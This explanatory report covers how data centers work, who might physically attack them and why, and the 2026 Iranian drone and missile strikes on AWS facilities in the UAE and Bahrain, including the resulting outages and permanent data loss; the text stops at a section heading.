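# Physical attacks on data centers: the threat, the case for foreseeing it, and how to prepare

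## What is a data center, and why is it called a soft target?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the power, cooling and network links they need. Banks, hospitals, telephone companies and governments run their software and keep their records in data centers, as do the companies behind websites, email, streaming video and artificial intelligence (AI). In 2007, the US Congress legally defined a data center as a facility that primarily contains equipment to "process, store, and transmit digital information". More than 5,000 data centers operate in the United States, according to *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, put the world total above 10,000.

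Many organisations that depend on a data center rent computing over the internet from a cloud company instead of owning the data center themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known hyperscale operators, which are cloud companies that run very large data centers. Some industry analysts use "hyperscale" only for a data center that can draw more than 100 megawatts (MW), holds at least 5,000 computers and covers at least 10,000 square feet. A site drawing 100 MW uses roughly as much electricity as 80,000 average American households.

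On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Two days later, Jones (2026) called many of the region's data centers "soft targets" in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. Security officials usually use that phrase for schools, stadiums and shopping malls. Whether it fits a building with guards, fences and locked doors depends on how the building works and what its owners meant to keep out.

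### Inside the building

From the road, a data center can look like a plain warehouse. Inside, computers called servers sit in long rows of tall metal racks. Servers use about 60 percent of the electricity in a modern data center on average, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage systems, which hold data and backups, use around 5 percent, and the switches and routers that move data within and out of the building use up to another 5 percent.

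Much of the rest of the electricity goes to cooling. Chips turn all the electricity they draw into heat, and without constant cooling the equipment would soon overheat. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) describes the two usual methods. The older one uses air conditioners to push cold air through the aisles between the racks. The newer one, which is common in AI data centers, pipes chilled liquid straight to the chips or submerges the servers in fluid. Cooling takes about 7 percent of the electricity at an efficient hyperscale site and more than 30 percent at a less efficient company data center, according to the IEA. Some large sites also use up to 5 million gallons of water a day for cooling.

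The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) explains that data centers generally get their electricity from the local utility. If that supply fails, batteries take over at once. They only need to last until the backup generators start, which can then power the building for as long as they have fuel. Operators seldom use either, but they need both because a bank or a hospital cannot accept even a few seconds without its computers.

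Engineers measure spare equipment against N, the amount a building needs to carry its full load. If the load requires four generators, N is four. An N+1 design has five, so one can fail without affecting the computers. A 2N design has eight, a complete second set. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reserves the term "fault-tolerant" for sites with at least 2N of everything, including the computing hardware.

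Fiber-optic cables connect a data center to its customers. Without a working cable, customers cannot use the data center even if it has power and cooling. For this reason, British government guidance includes a question for owners about whether their communications lines enter by physically separate routes.

Data centers need people to repair them, even though the machines run unattended. In October 2021 a faulty setting on one piece of network equipment cut the links between the data centers of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Billions of users lost those services for more than six hours. Engineers could not repair the fault remotely and had to travel to the buildings, which prolonged the outage, according to *Data centre security* (2023), guidance for data center owners from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and National Cyber Security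 Centre. That outage involved no physical damage, which would take more people to repair, as well as spare parts.

### Regions and availability zones

Spare generators do not help if the whole building burns. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the four data centers on the French cloud company OVHcloud's campus in Strasbourg and damaged another. A campus is the industry's word for several data center buildings on a single site, often with shared power and cooling. OVHcloud told its clients, including the French government, to start their disaster recovery plans.

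Cloud companies try to limit such losses by spreading their buildings out. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs groups of data centers in separate geographic areas called regions. Each region has several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and physical security, so a local fault in one zone should leave the others running. According to AWS's *Availability Zones* documentation, the zones in a region are up to 60 miles (about 100 km) apart and share no generators or cooling equipment. AWS also updates its own software at different times in different zones, so that a bad update cannot bring them all down together.

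A bank might run its card payments in two zones of one region. When a customer pays for groceries, the bank's software in the first zone deducts the money from the account and sends a copy of the new balance to the second zone. The bank approves the payment only after the second zone confirms the copy, which engineers call synchronous replication. If a flood then disables the first zone, the bank sends all new payments to the second zone, which already has a record of every approved payment. Customers may notice a short delay or nothing at all. A bank that used only the first zone would have to stop taking payments until that zone was working again.

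Zones stay fairly close together because distance delays the messages between them. Light travels about 200 km through glass fiber in a thousandth of a second, so a message to a zone 100 km away and the reply take about that long in total, plus a little for the equipment. Between data centers 5,000 km apart, the same exchange would take about fifty times as long, which would slow every transaction in a busy payment system. A bank that also wants protection against the loss of a whole region has to arrange another copy elsewhere, because AWS does not automatically copy customers' data to other regions.

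If two zones each fail on one day in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same day only once in a million days. That figure no longer holds if a single event can reach both zones.

An AI campus differs from an ordinary cloud site in its chips, its power use and the kind of work it does. Ordinary sites mostly use general-purpose processors (CPUs) to run websites, databases and business software for many customers at once. AI work needs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out very large numbers of calculations in parallel. An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical data center CPU, according to the Congressional Research Service. Training, the long computation that produces an AI model, can occupy more than 100,000 GPUs. At 1,000 watts each, 100,000 GPUs would need 100 MW, not counting cooling. By 2027, a single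 rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak power demand of 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Some projects now exceed a gigawatt, or 1,000 MW. The boundary between the two types of site is blurred because operators are refitting older data centers to hold both kinds of chip, and bills before the US Congress have set the threshold for an AI data center at anything from 20 to 100 MW.

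### Kinds of attack and attacker

A physical attack is deliberate damage to a site, its staff or its supplies by force, fire, explosives, drones or missiles. This excludes hacking, even when hacking stops the same machines. The American Security Project uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which someone exploits physical access to people, property or equipment to commit theft, espionage or localised damage, and it treats military strikes separately. That division may suit a security manager, who needs different measures against a thief and against a missile. The first definition is more useful for anyone asking whether a service will survive, because it includes the Gulf strikes and leaves out spying that damages nothing.

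A non-state actor is a person or group that is not part of a government. The UN Security Council used a similar definition in a 2004 resolution on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* notes that the concept is broader than "terrorist". It covers an organised extremist group, a lone arsonist or an employee with a grudge.

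"Hostile state" has no comparable definition. In plain use, it means a government that attacks another country's people or property, or prepares to. The state need not be hostile to the country where the data center stands. The data centers that Iran hit in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonged to an American company.

Officials call the space between peace and open war the grey zone. A grey-zone attack is a hostile act by a state that stays below the level of war. Such attacks are often deniable and carried out through hired people. US intelligence agencies agreed on common terms in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024). They describe a grey-zone campaign as one "intended to remain below the perceived threshold for direct armed conflict", and list indirect methods and deliberate ambiguity about the sponsor among its usual features. They define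 a proxy as someone who acts at least partly on behalf of a foreign state or other sponsor, or takes its support.

An arsonist who sets fire to a company's building over a private grievance is a non-state actor. If a foreign intelligence service paid for the fire through a chain of intermediaries, it was a grey-zone attack, though the damage is the same and the arsonist may not know who supplied the money. Investigators may be unable to tell the two apart for some time, and a sponsor who wants to deny involvement relies on that. The Gulf strikes were not grey-zone attacks, because they took place during a war and the National Intelligence Council applies the label only to what states do outside armed conflict.

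### What ordinary security is for

Operators have guarded data centers carefully for a long time. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026), an article for a data center trade association, lists the familiar measures: perimeter fences, cameras, guards, badges, visitor logs, locked cages around equipment, and "mantraps", which are double-door entries whose second door opens only after the first has closed. Kleyman writes that many operators regarded physical security as a mature function that was important but not always strategic.

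Most of these measures deal with people who want to get in. Fences and cameras discourage trespassers and thieves. A mantrap stops a stranger from slipping through behind an employee, and a cage keeps one customer's technicians away from another customer's machines. The log records who was in the room when something went missing. Sheprak interviewed Brian Higgins, a former New Jersey police chief, in January 2026 for *The Looming Threat Landscape for Data Centers*. Higgins mentioned sabotage of the utilities that supply a site, but the physical threats he listed were mostly of this everyday kind: trespass, copper theft, vandalism, vehicles running into fences, protests that block a road, and contractors or employees who abuse their access. Industry surveys that the American Security Project cites found insider breaches five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders.

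Other measures protect against accidents and breakdowns. Fire suppression systems put out electrical fires before they spread to the next room, and batteries and generators supply power when the grid fails. Availability zones protect against events that affect a whole district. AWS keeps its zones apart because of dangers such as earthquakes, fires, tornadoes, floods, and failures of power, water and fiber. It doesn't list attacks, and although the list only gives examples, it is a fair guide to what the designers had in mind.

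Official advice was similar. In the 2023 version of *Data centre security*, the British agencies judged that attempts to disrupt a data center, by physical attack or destructive hacking, were less likely than attempts to steal or corrupt its data. That was a reasonable reading of the record in early 2023. They also observed that worst-case planning tended to focus on natural hazards, power cuts, hardware failures and denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a service with internet traffic. But they did ask owners whether essential equipment rooms were protected against attack and sabotage. A shorter version for company leaders, NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, added that the knock-on effects of a lost service "can be huge".

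John Bekisz, who advises data center companies at the security consultancy Guidepost, told Jones that operators have long worried about domestic and foreign terrorism, and that some fit blast-proof windows, vehicle barriers and doors that resist forced entry. Protection against missiles, however, "has not been the top priority".

An operator can be very strict about entry and still have little defence against force from outside. Guards and badge readers work well at keeping out unauthorised people, but they cannot stop a drone or a missile. Spare equipment has a similar limit, because a second generator helps only if whatever stopped the first has not also stopped the second.

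### A disputed label

A data center hardly fits the official American definition of a soft target. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2018) described soft targets and crowded places as locations that many people can easily reach and that have little protection, such as schools, hotels, places of worship, restaurants and parks. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2019) likewise wrote of places that are easy to enter and attract large numbers of people. A data center has a small staff, admits no casual visitors, and is usually better protected than an ordinary office building. The harm would also differ, because an attack on a stadium injures the people inside, while most people harmed by the loss of a data center are elsewhere, trying to pay for something or open a patient's file.

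Analysts who called data centers soft targets in 2026 meant that they are valuable places an attacker can easily reach or damage because nobody built or guarded them to withstand attack, whether or not they are crowded. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, was discussing how data centers would fare in a war when he called them "pretty soft targets" in *Iran's Data Center Drone Strikes Preview Peril Ahead For Big Tech*, an article from the commercial property publication Bisnow. The article acknowledges that data centers are already highly secure, with strict access rules and designs that can withstand natural disasters, but says most of their designers did not have military weapons in mind.

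Even in that sense the label can mislead, because it suggests that data centers are unusually fragile. Jesse Marks, whose essay Jones quotes, argues that a ballistic missile is inherently no more dangerous to AI hardware than to an oil refinery or a desalination plant. Gulf governments have long defended both kinds of plant as critical national infrastructure. For Marks, the practical question is whether they will extend the same air defences to data centers or keep treating them as commercial property. This framing seems better, because a refinery would also be a soft target if it had only its own fence and guards, and no company's guards can shoot down a missile. How soft a data center is therefore depends on who is attacking and what the state is prepared to defend, as well as on the building.

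## Why would anyone attack a data center?

An attacker might choose a data center for its economic importance, its military use, its symbolism, or its effects on the neighbourhood. The reason would depend on the attacker. A government at war might want to disrupt military computing, while a resident might be angry that the noise of the cooling fans keeps them awake.

### Economic weight

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates that American spending on data centers and the computing and communications equipment inside them has reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects that it will average about 3.6 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than the country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took.

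Much of this money goes into a few places. A campus that draws a gigawatt costs about $41 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is New Carlisle, which Amazon and the AI company Anthropic share. In November its computers alone could draw about 1,037 MW. Two other sites exceeded 800 MW, which is about what the whole city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its site estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. It also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

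The share of GDP overstates how much the buildout adds to the American economy. Furman estimates that it has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP counts what a country produces, so a billion dollars spent on imported chips adds a billion to investment and subtracts a billion as imports. Destroying a building full of imported chips would likewise be a huge loss for its owner and insurers but would barely reduce national output. Furman also simulated the end of the whole boom, including the loss of the stock market gains that came with it. Growth fell by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession. That result comes from one model, but no single attack would come close to ending the boom.

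Attackers may be more tempted by the chance to push down share prices. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release in 2022. RUSI's analysts say an enemy of the United States might attack an American company's data center rather than a Chinese one partly because technology companies make up so much of the stock market.

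The best economic reason to attack a data center is that so many organisations depend on it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 percent of global cloud infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to industry figures in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Customers are also concentrated in a few of each company's regions. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026), a paper on how governments can keep control of their cloud systems in a crisis, attributes this to shorter delays, a wider choice of connected services, and regulation.

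An outage in October 2025 gave a rough measure of that dependence. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as AWS's most popular region, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* attributes it to a software fault affecting DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its network address in a directory. One piece of AWS software draws up lists of current addresses, and three copies of another, each in a different availability zone, enter those lists in the directory. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list over a newer one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that old list, leaving the directory with no address for DynamoDB.

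Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had built up such a backlog that it stalled, and the company had no established procedure for getting it running again. For hours customers had trouble starting new servers. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region also lost one way of signing in to a data analysis service, because it relied on a login system in Virginia. Users had trouble with many services, including Snapchat, the McDonald's app and the online broker Robinhood. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 11 million reports about more than 2,500 companies, according to the Salina Post (2025). The number of complaints doesn't show how many people lost a service or for how long.

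A software fault caused the outage, not an attack. The buildings were intact, and servers that were already running kept running. The outage is good evidence of how much depends on one region, but it is a poor guide to what an attack on one building would do. A software fault can spread through a whole region at once, as this one did. Physical damage would probably affect fewer services and take much longer to repair.

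Dependence on data centers mainly attracts states that want to harm an opponent, since one strike hurts the operator and every organisation that rents from it. Vogt and Kollars make this point for the Modern War Institute. Dependence may also attract extremists who want disruption for its own sake. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cites a review of fifty years of attacks on infrastructure, which found that attackers with quite different ideologies had sometimes hoped to cause disruption well beyond the place they damaged.

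### Military use

Armed forces rent computing for many of the same reasons banks do. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers to show commanders where both sides' forces are. It runs on a public cloud, which officers reach over a network from wherever they are. If it ran only on computers in a headquarters, one missile could destroy both the headquarters and the system. When Russian missiles hit Ukraine's command sites, the government moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems and kept operating with little interruption, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*.

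The US military buys cloud services through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also hosts the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to help American forces analyse intelligence and find targets. RUSI notes that Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military too.

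A dual-use data center serves both civilian and military users. An enemy that disabled one might hope to slow the other side's planning, or to cut its commanders off from their intelligence. But some military data centers have no civilian customers, and an air force and an online shop can rent from the same company without sharing a building. The Foreign Policy Research Institute therefore seems to go too far when it argues that the boundary between civilian computing and military command "has effectively vanished".

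An attacker also struggles to find out which buildings matter. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where each client's software runs, and they can move it from one region to another. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the data centers it hit in March 2026. With so little information, an attacker cannot count on disabling anything military and may destroy a bank's records instead. Ukraine's experience is another reason to doubt the value of such attacks, since its government moved to the cloud because the cloud was harder to knock out than a headquarters.

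The strike might still work as a warning to companies that sell to the enemy's armed forces, and for that the attacker only needs to know which company has the contract. This is mostly a motive for hostile states, but a militant who opposes a particular war could reason the same way, with even less idea of what the building contains.

### Symbolism and the accountability gap

Vogt and Kollars expect terrorist groups to see data centers as symbols of the West. They do not explain how a building that most people would mistake for a warehouse becomes a symbol. In April 2026, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, proposed one explanation, which he called the "accountability gap".

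Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to review disability claims, and the software wrongly stops a man's payments. He calls the agency, and a clerk tells him the system made the decision. The agency bought the system from a contractor, who built it on a model from an AI company whose engineers have never heard of him. Nobody at these organizations decided to stop his payments, though they all contributed to the outcome. An appeal would take months and a lawyer he cannot afford, so he concludes that complaining is useless.

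Most people in his position stay angry and do nothing violent. Research on political violence suggests that people are more likely to act on their discontent when they can identify someone to blame. The man cannot find that person, so he may blame a part of the system he can see, such as a well-known executive, a local official or the data center beside the highway. The Counter Extremism Project summarises the argument by saying that data centers "give an evasive system a physical address". Veilleux-Lepage adds that AI is spreading faster than governments can write rules and set up appeals, which leaves more people without a remedy they trust.

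Someone who attacked a data center because they feared that AI would destroy humanity would be trying to prevent a future harm rather than to punish anyone. They would see the data center more as a machine to be stopped than as a symbol.

Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that this framework is theoretical, that he did not test it on a representative set of cases, and that it does not predict when or how often violence will happen. He treats grievance as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence. Hundreds of millions of people have similar worries about AI, but only a handful have allegedly carried out attacks because of them.

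The theory also gives little reason to expect an attack on a building in particular, because it counts visible people among the substitutes. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a man with attacking the home of an AI company's chief executive, and someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data center. If those attacks were about AI, the attackers had little trouble finding people to blame, which the theory allows for. For now, the theory is more useful for explaining how someone who belongs to no movement might come to hate a data center than for predicting what that person would do.

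The attackers it describes are non-state actors, often not part of any group, such as a worker who lost a job to automation or a relative of someone an AI system harmed. Some might come to hold views that researchers call anti-technology extremism, which is support for violence against people or property because of the harm that technology is believed to do to people or nature. The Counter Extremism Project stresses that this is not a single ideology, and that its grievances appear on the left, on the right and among people who belong to neither.

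### Local grievances

Neighbours have more concrete complaints, about electricity prices, water, noise and land use. American data centers consumed about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and could consume between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028, according to Department of Energy figures that the Counter Extremism Project cites. National averages understate the burden on places where data centers cluster. Nearby residents hear the fans, watch fields disappear and worry about their power bills, though the people who benefit may live anywhere.

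More communities are about to have this experience. Vogt and Kollars report for the Modern War Institute that developers plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. One proposed campus in Utah would cover 40,000 acres (more than 60 square miles).

Local grievance is a weak motive for violence, though. Most opponents want officials to refuse a permit, limit the noise or make the company pay for its own power lines, and they can pursue these goals at a public meeting, in court or at an election. Burning down a data center would not lower their electricity bills. The Counter Extremism Project says most opposition is lawful, and cites the Soufan Center, a security research group, which found hundreds of online posts with threatening language but judged them a small fraction of the wider discussion.

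A few people may still conclude that the meeting was a sham because the decision had already been made. Anyone who attacked for this reason would probably be a local resident acting alone or with a friend or two. Police would have trouble spotting such a person in advance, because counterterrorism systems are mostly designed to detect known organisations, flows of money and declared ideologies, and a resident angry about a planning decision may have no link to any of these.

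### Importance alone does not make a target

A site's importance is a better guide to how bad its loss would be than to whether anyone will try to destroy it. Hospitals and waterworks matter more to most people than any data center does, yet in countries at peace hardly anyone sets out to destroy them. Attackers usually want the damage to serve a purpose, and many of them care what potential supporters will think. A group that cut off a town's water would be hurting the people it wanted to win over.

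This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the gigawatts and billions of dollars alone that an attack is imminent, but the comparison has limits. A hospital has few enemies, while a data center may belong to a foreign company that sells to an army and may also be the subject of a bitter local dispute. Its attackers can tell themselves that they are hurting only a rich corporation, because they don't see the patients and shoppers who would lose a service.

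The comparison is also less reassuring in wartime, when armies have repeatedly hit hospitals and waterworks. Cloud computing had been growing in importance for years, but according to RUSI, nobody had used military weapons against a public cloud before March 2026. That changed once a state at war with the United States had American-owned data centers within range of its drones.

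## What happened when Iran struck data centers in the Gulf?

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states that host American bases, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. AWS had opened cloud regions in Bahrain in 2019 and the UAE in 2022. On September 15, the company told customers that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

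In March, around the start of April, and in July, Iran hit sites that AWS uses. AWS described the March damage in some detail but has said very little about the later strikes. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Iranian claims, satellite images and the status pages of companies that rent from AWS.

### The first strikes

In its first notice about the UAE, AWS wrote that "objects" had struck a data center in one availability zone at around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1 and started a fire. It did not mention drones. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. AWS expected to restore connections within several hours, according to the notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. A second UAE zone also failed.

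Accounts of the timing disagree. When it is 4:30 a.m. in Seattle, it is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, but RUSI puts the strikes before sunrise and the Bahrain damage on the same morning. AWS posted its first notice about Bahrain at 05:56 UTC on March 2, according to the time-stamped copies in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). That was just before 9 a.m. on March 2 in Bahrain and still the evening of March 1 in Seattle. All three incidents are usually dated March 1, but the one in Bahrain therefore probably happened on March 2 local time.

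AWS at first called the problem in Bahrain a "localized power issue". About eighteen hours later it said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that in Bahrain "a drone strike in close proximity to one of our facilities" had damaged its equipment or buildings. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and in some places the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

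RUSI attributes the Bahrain damage to debris, while an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), says a drone landed nearby. Both accounts can be true, because a drone that explodes near a building can throw debris at it. AWS did not say what reached the building. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) goes further than AWS did and says that drones or missiles struck all three data centers.

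AWS's forecasts for Bahrain worsened within hours. Its engineers first expected the repair to take many hours, then at least a day, and by the evening of March 2 they had no new estimate. On the morning of March 2, AWS recommended that customers use the other zones in Bahrain, but before the next morning it was urging them to consider moving their data and software out of the Middle East.

### Who lost service

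The AWS notices reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* show that the company never gave a total for the services affected. It named seven as examples, including the servers it rents out, its main file store (S3) and the DynamoDB database, along with the tools customers use to control their accounts. The real number was almost certainly higher, since many other AWS services rely on S3 and DynamoDB. The third UAE zone kept running, but some services there faltered because they depended on the two damaged zones.

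AWS tried to restore what it could with software while the buildings were still out of action. For example, it updated S3 to work with the remaining equipment. Customers in the UAE could soon save and open new files, but they still had trouble opening many files saved before the strikes, because software cannot read a file from a machine that has no power. AWS said full access to the older files would have to wait until it repaired the infrastructure.

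The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The article also notes that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

Companies that build products on AWS had to explain the outage to their own customers. One was MongoDB, which runs databases for other businesses. On March 2, MongoDB warned in its public log of the incident, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that databases kept only in the UAE region might be completely unavailable. Backup operations for those databases were impaired too. Customers who also had copies in an unaffected region could expect little or no disruption.

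Kong, whose software manages the connections between other companies' programs, tried to move its damaged UAE service to Bahrain. Bahrain was a natural choice for a company that wanted to stay in the Gulf, but it was also within range of Iranian attacks. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that critical AWS services there were not responding. On the evening of March 2, Gulf time, Kong's engineers restored a read-only version of the service, which let customers download their existing settings but not change them.

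### Threats and the loss of Bahrain

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility for the March strikes. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, the IRGC said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, later published a list of what the IRGC considered "legitimate targets". RUSI reports that the list included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

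By early April the Guard had published a list of about eighteen companies. Particle News' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Claims Strike on Amazon Cloud Site in Bahrain* names nine of them: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, Boeing, Tesla, HP, Intel and IBM. The threat extended well beyond companies that rent out computing, to makers of aircraft and cars.

Meanwhile, service in the Bahrain region was getting worse. The unsigned engineering reference sysdesign-wiki dates a second disruption there to March 23, after more drone activity. MongoDB's log supports roughly that date. On March 25 MongoDB was still reporting trouble in only one Bahrain zone, but the next day it warned that customers could not modify their databases anywhere in the region.

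*Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported on April 1 that Iranian missiles had struck a building that holds AWS equipment and belongs to Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications operator. The strike damaged servers. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Apple and other American companies in the region a day before the strike. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

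The Guard claimed an attack on Amazon in Bahrain on April 2, perhaps meaning the same one, and said it had "attacked and destroyed" the site. Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the Guard called the strike retaliation for assassinations. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the Guard called it its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms. That is odd, because the Guard also claimed the March strikes, but it may have been counting only from its latest warning.

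Whatever hit the site, AWS's Bahrain region became unavailable in April, when a second zone failed, as AWS later confirmed. On April 1 MongoDB wrote that its customers' databases there were not running, and that nobody could move them elsewhere or restore them from backups held in Bahrain. Before that, customers had a little over three weeks to leave fairly easily, from AWS's first advice to copy data abroad until the trouble MongoDB reported on March 26.

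On April 30, AWS told customers that repairs in its UAE and Bahrain regions would take several months, and it suspended the relevant billing. The UAE region was still running some customers' software, but AWS said the region could not support applications reliably. AWS described the Bahrain region as unavailable.

Public outage records can badly understate how long an event like this lasts. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, although the region was still down. MongoDB marked its entry resolved on September 3 to tidy up its status page, but said in the same post that the problem was continuing. A typical recovery time calculated from such records would be much too short.

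### The July missiles

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17. It collapsed after Iran allegedly attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz on July 7, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. The two sides then traded retaliatory attacks, and American forces bombed a nuclear power plant Iran was building at Darkhovin. Iran's Revolutionary Guard gave that bombing as its reason for firing cruise missiles at an AWS data center in Bahrain.

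The Guard announced the missile strike on July 21 and claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could verify the claim that day, and Amazon, Bahrain and the United States offered no immediate comment, according to Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). On July 24 the Guard said it had destroyed what remained of the data center, which it alleged was gathering intelligence for the American military, according to Sputnik's *伊朗伊斯兰革命卫队声称已摧毁亚马逊在巴林数据中心的残余建筑* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media.

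Better evidence came from outside Iran. ICTbusiness reports that Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit that records political violence, found that Iranian forces had struck the Batelco-run site on July 18 and 21, and a second site on July 24. The Guard released detailed satellite pictures of damage at both sites. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Bloomberg News checked them against independent images from a European Space Agency satellite, which also showed damage.

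The European images have a lower resolution than the ones Iran released. They are good evidence that missiles hit the two sites, but they show little about whether any equipment inside survived. The claim that the sites were "destroyed" still comes from the Guard, which had already used that word in April about an Amazon site in Bahrain.

Tom's Hardware noted that the July strikes had no visible effect on Amazon's services because the company had long since moved its customers elsewhere. It also reported that the Guard had directly threatened Microsoft, Apple, Google and Stargate, a $30 billion data center project that involves OpenAI. The article places Stargate in Dubai, but the campus is in Abu Dhabi.

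### What Amazon could not restore

AWS posted its final assessment of the data on September 15. In the UAE, it could not restore anything "hosted exclusively" in the zone where it had reported a fire on March 1. It was still working on the other two zones and on the services that all three share. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything held only in that region, regardless of zone.

AWS said the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". A multi-AZ service keeps copies in more than one availability zone (AZ). AWS had designed these services on the assumption that some of a region's zones would survive, but the war damaged too many of them in Bahrain.

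Suppose a clinic in Bahrain kept its patient records only in two of the region's zones. If the March strike disabled one of them, the clinic could have kept working from the other. In April it would have lost access to both copies, and in September it would have learned that AWS could not recover either. A clinic that also kept an up-to-date copy in Frankfurt could have opened its records from there. In the UAE, a clinic with one copy in the worst-hit zone and another in a different zone might still recover its records.

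AWS said that most Bahrain customers moved out before the region failed in April, and that most UAE customers had restarted in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. For the remaining Bahrain customers, the company used backups where they existed and otherwise looked for ways to reduce the harm from the missing data. It did not say how many customers had not moved or restarted, how many lost data, or how much and what kind of data they lost.

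In Bahrain, the March drones initially damaged only one zone, and for about three weeks customers could copy data out of the region. The second zone failed in April, and missiles hit two sites in July while AWS was still looking for ways to recover the remaining data. Some of that data may have been recoverable until the July strikes, which AWS does not mention in its September notice. Press reports generally trace the permanent loss to the March drones, which oversimplifies what happened in Bahrain.

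As of the September notices, neither region was back to normal. AWS was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and promised an update on restoring services there "in the coming months". It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. AWS said it remained committed to customers in both countries but gave no date for reopening.

### Did Iran mean to hit them?

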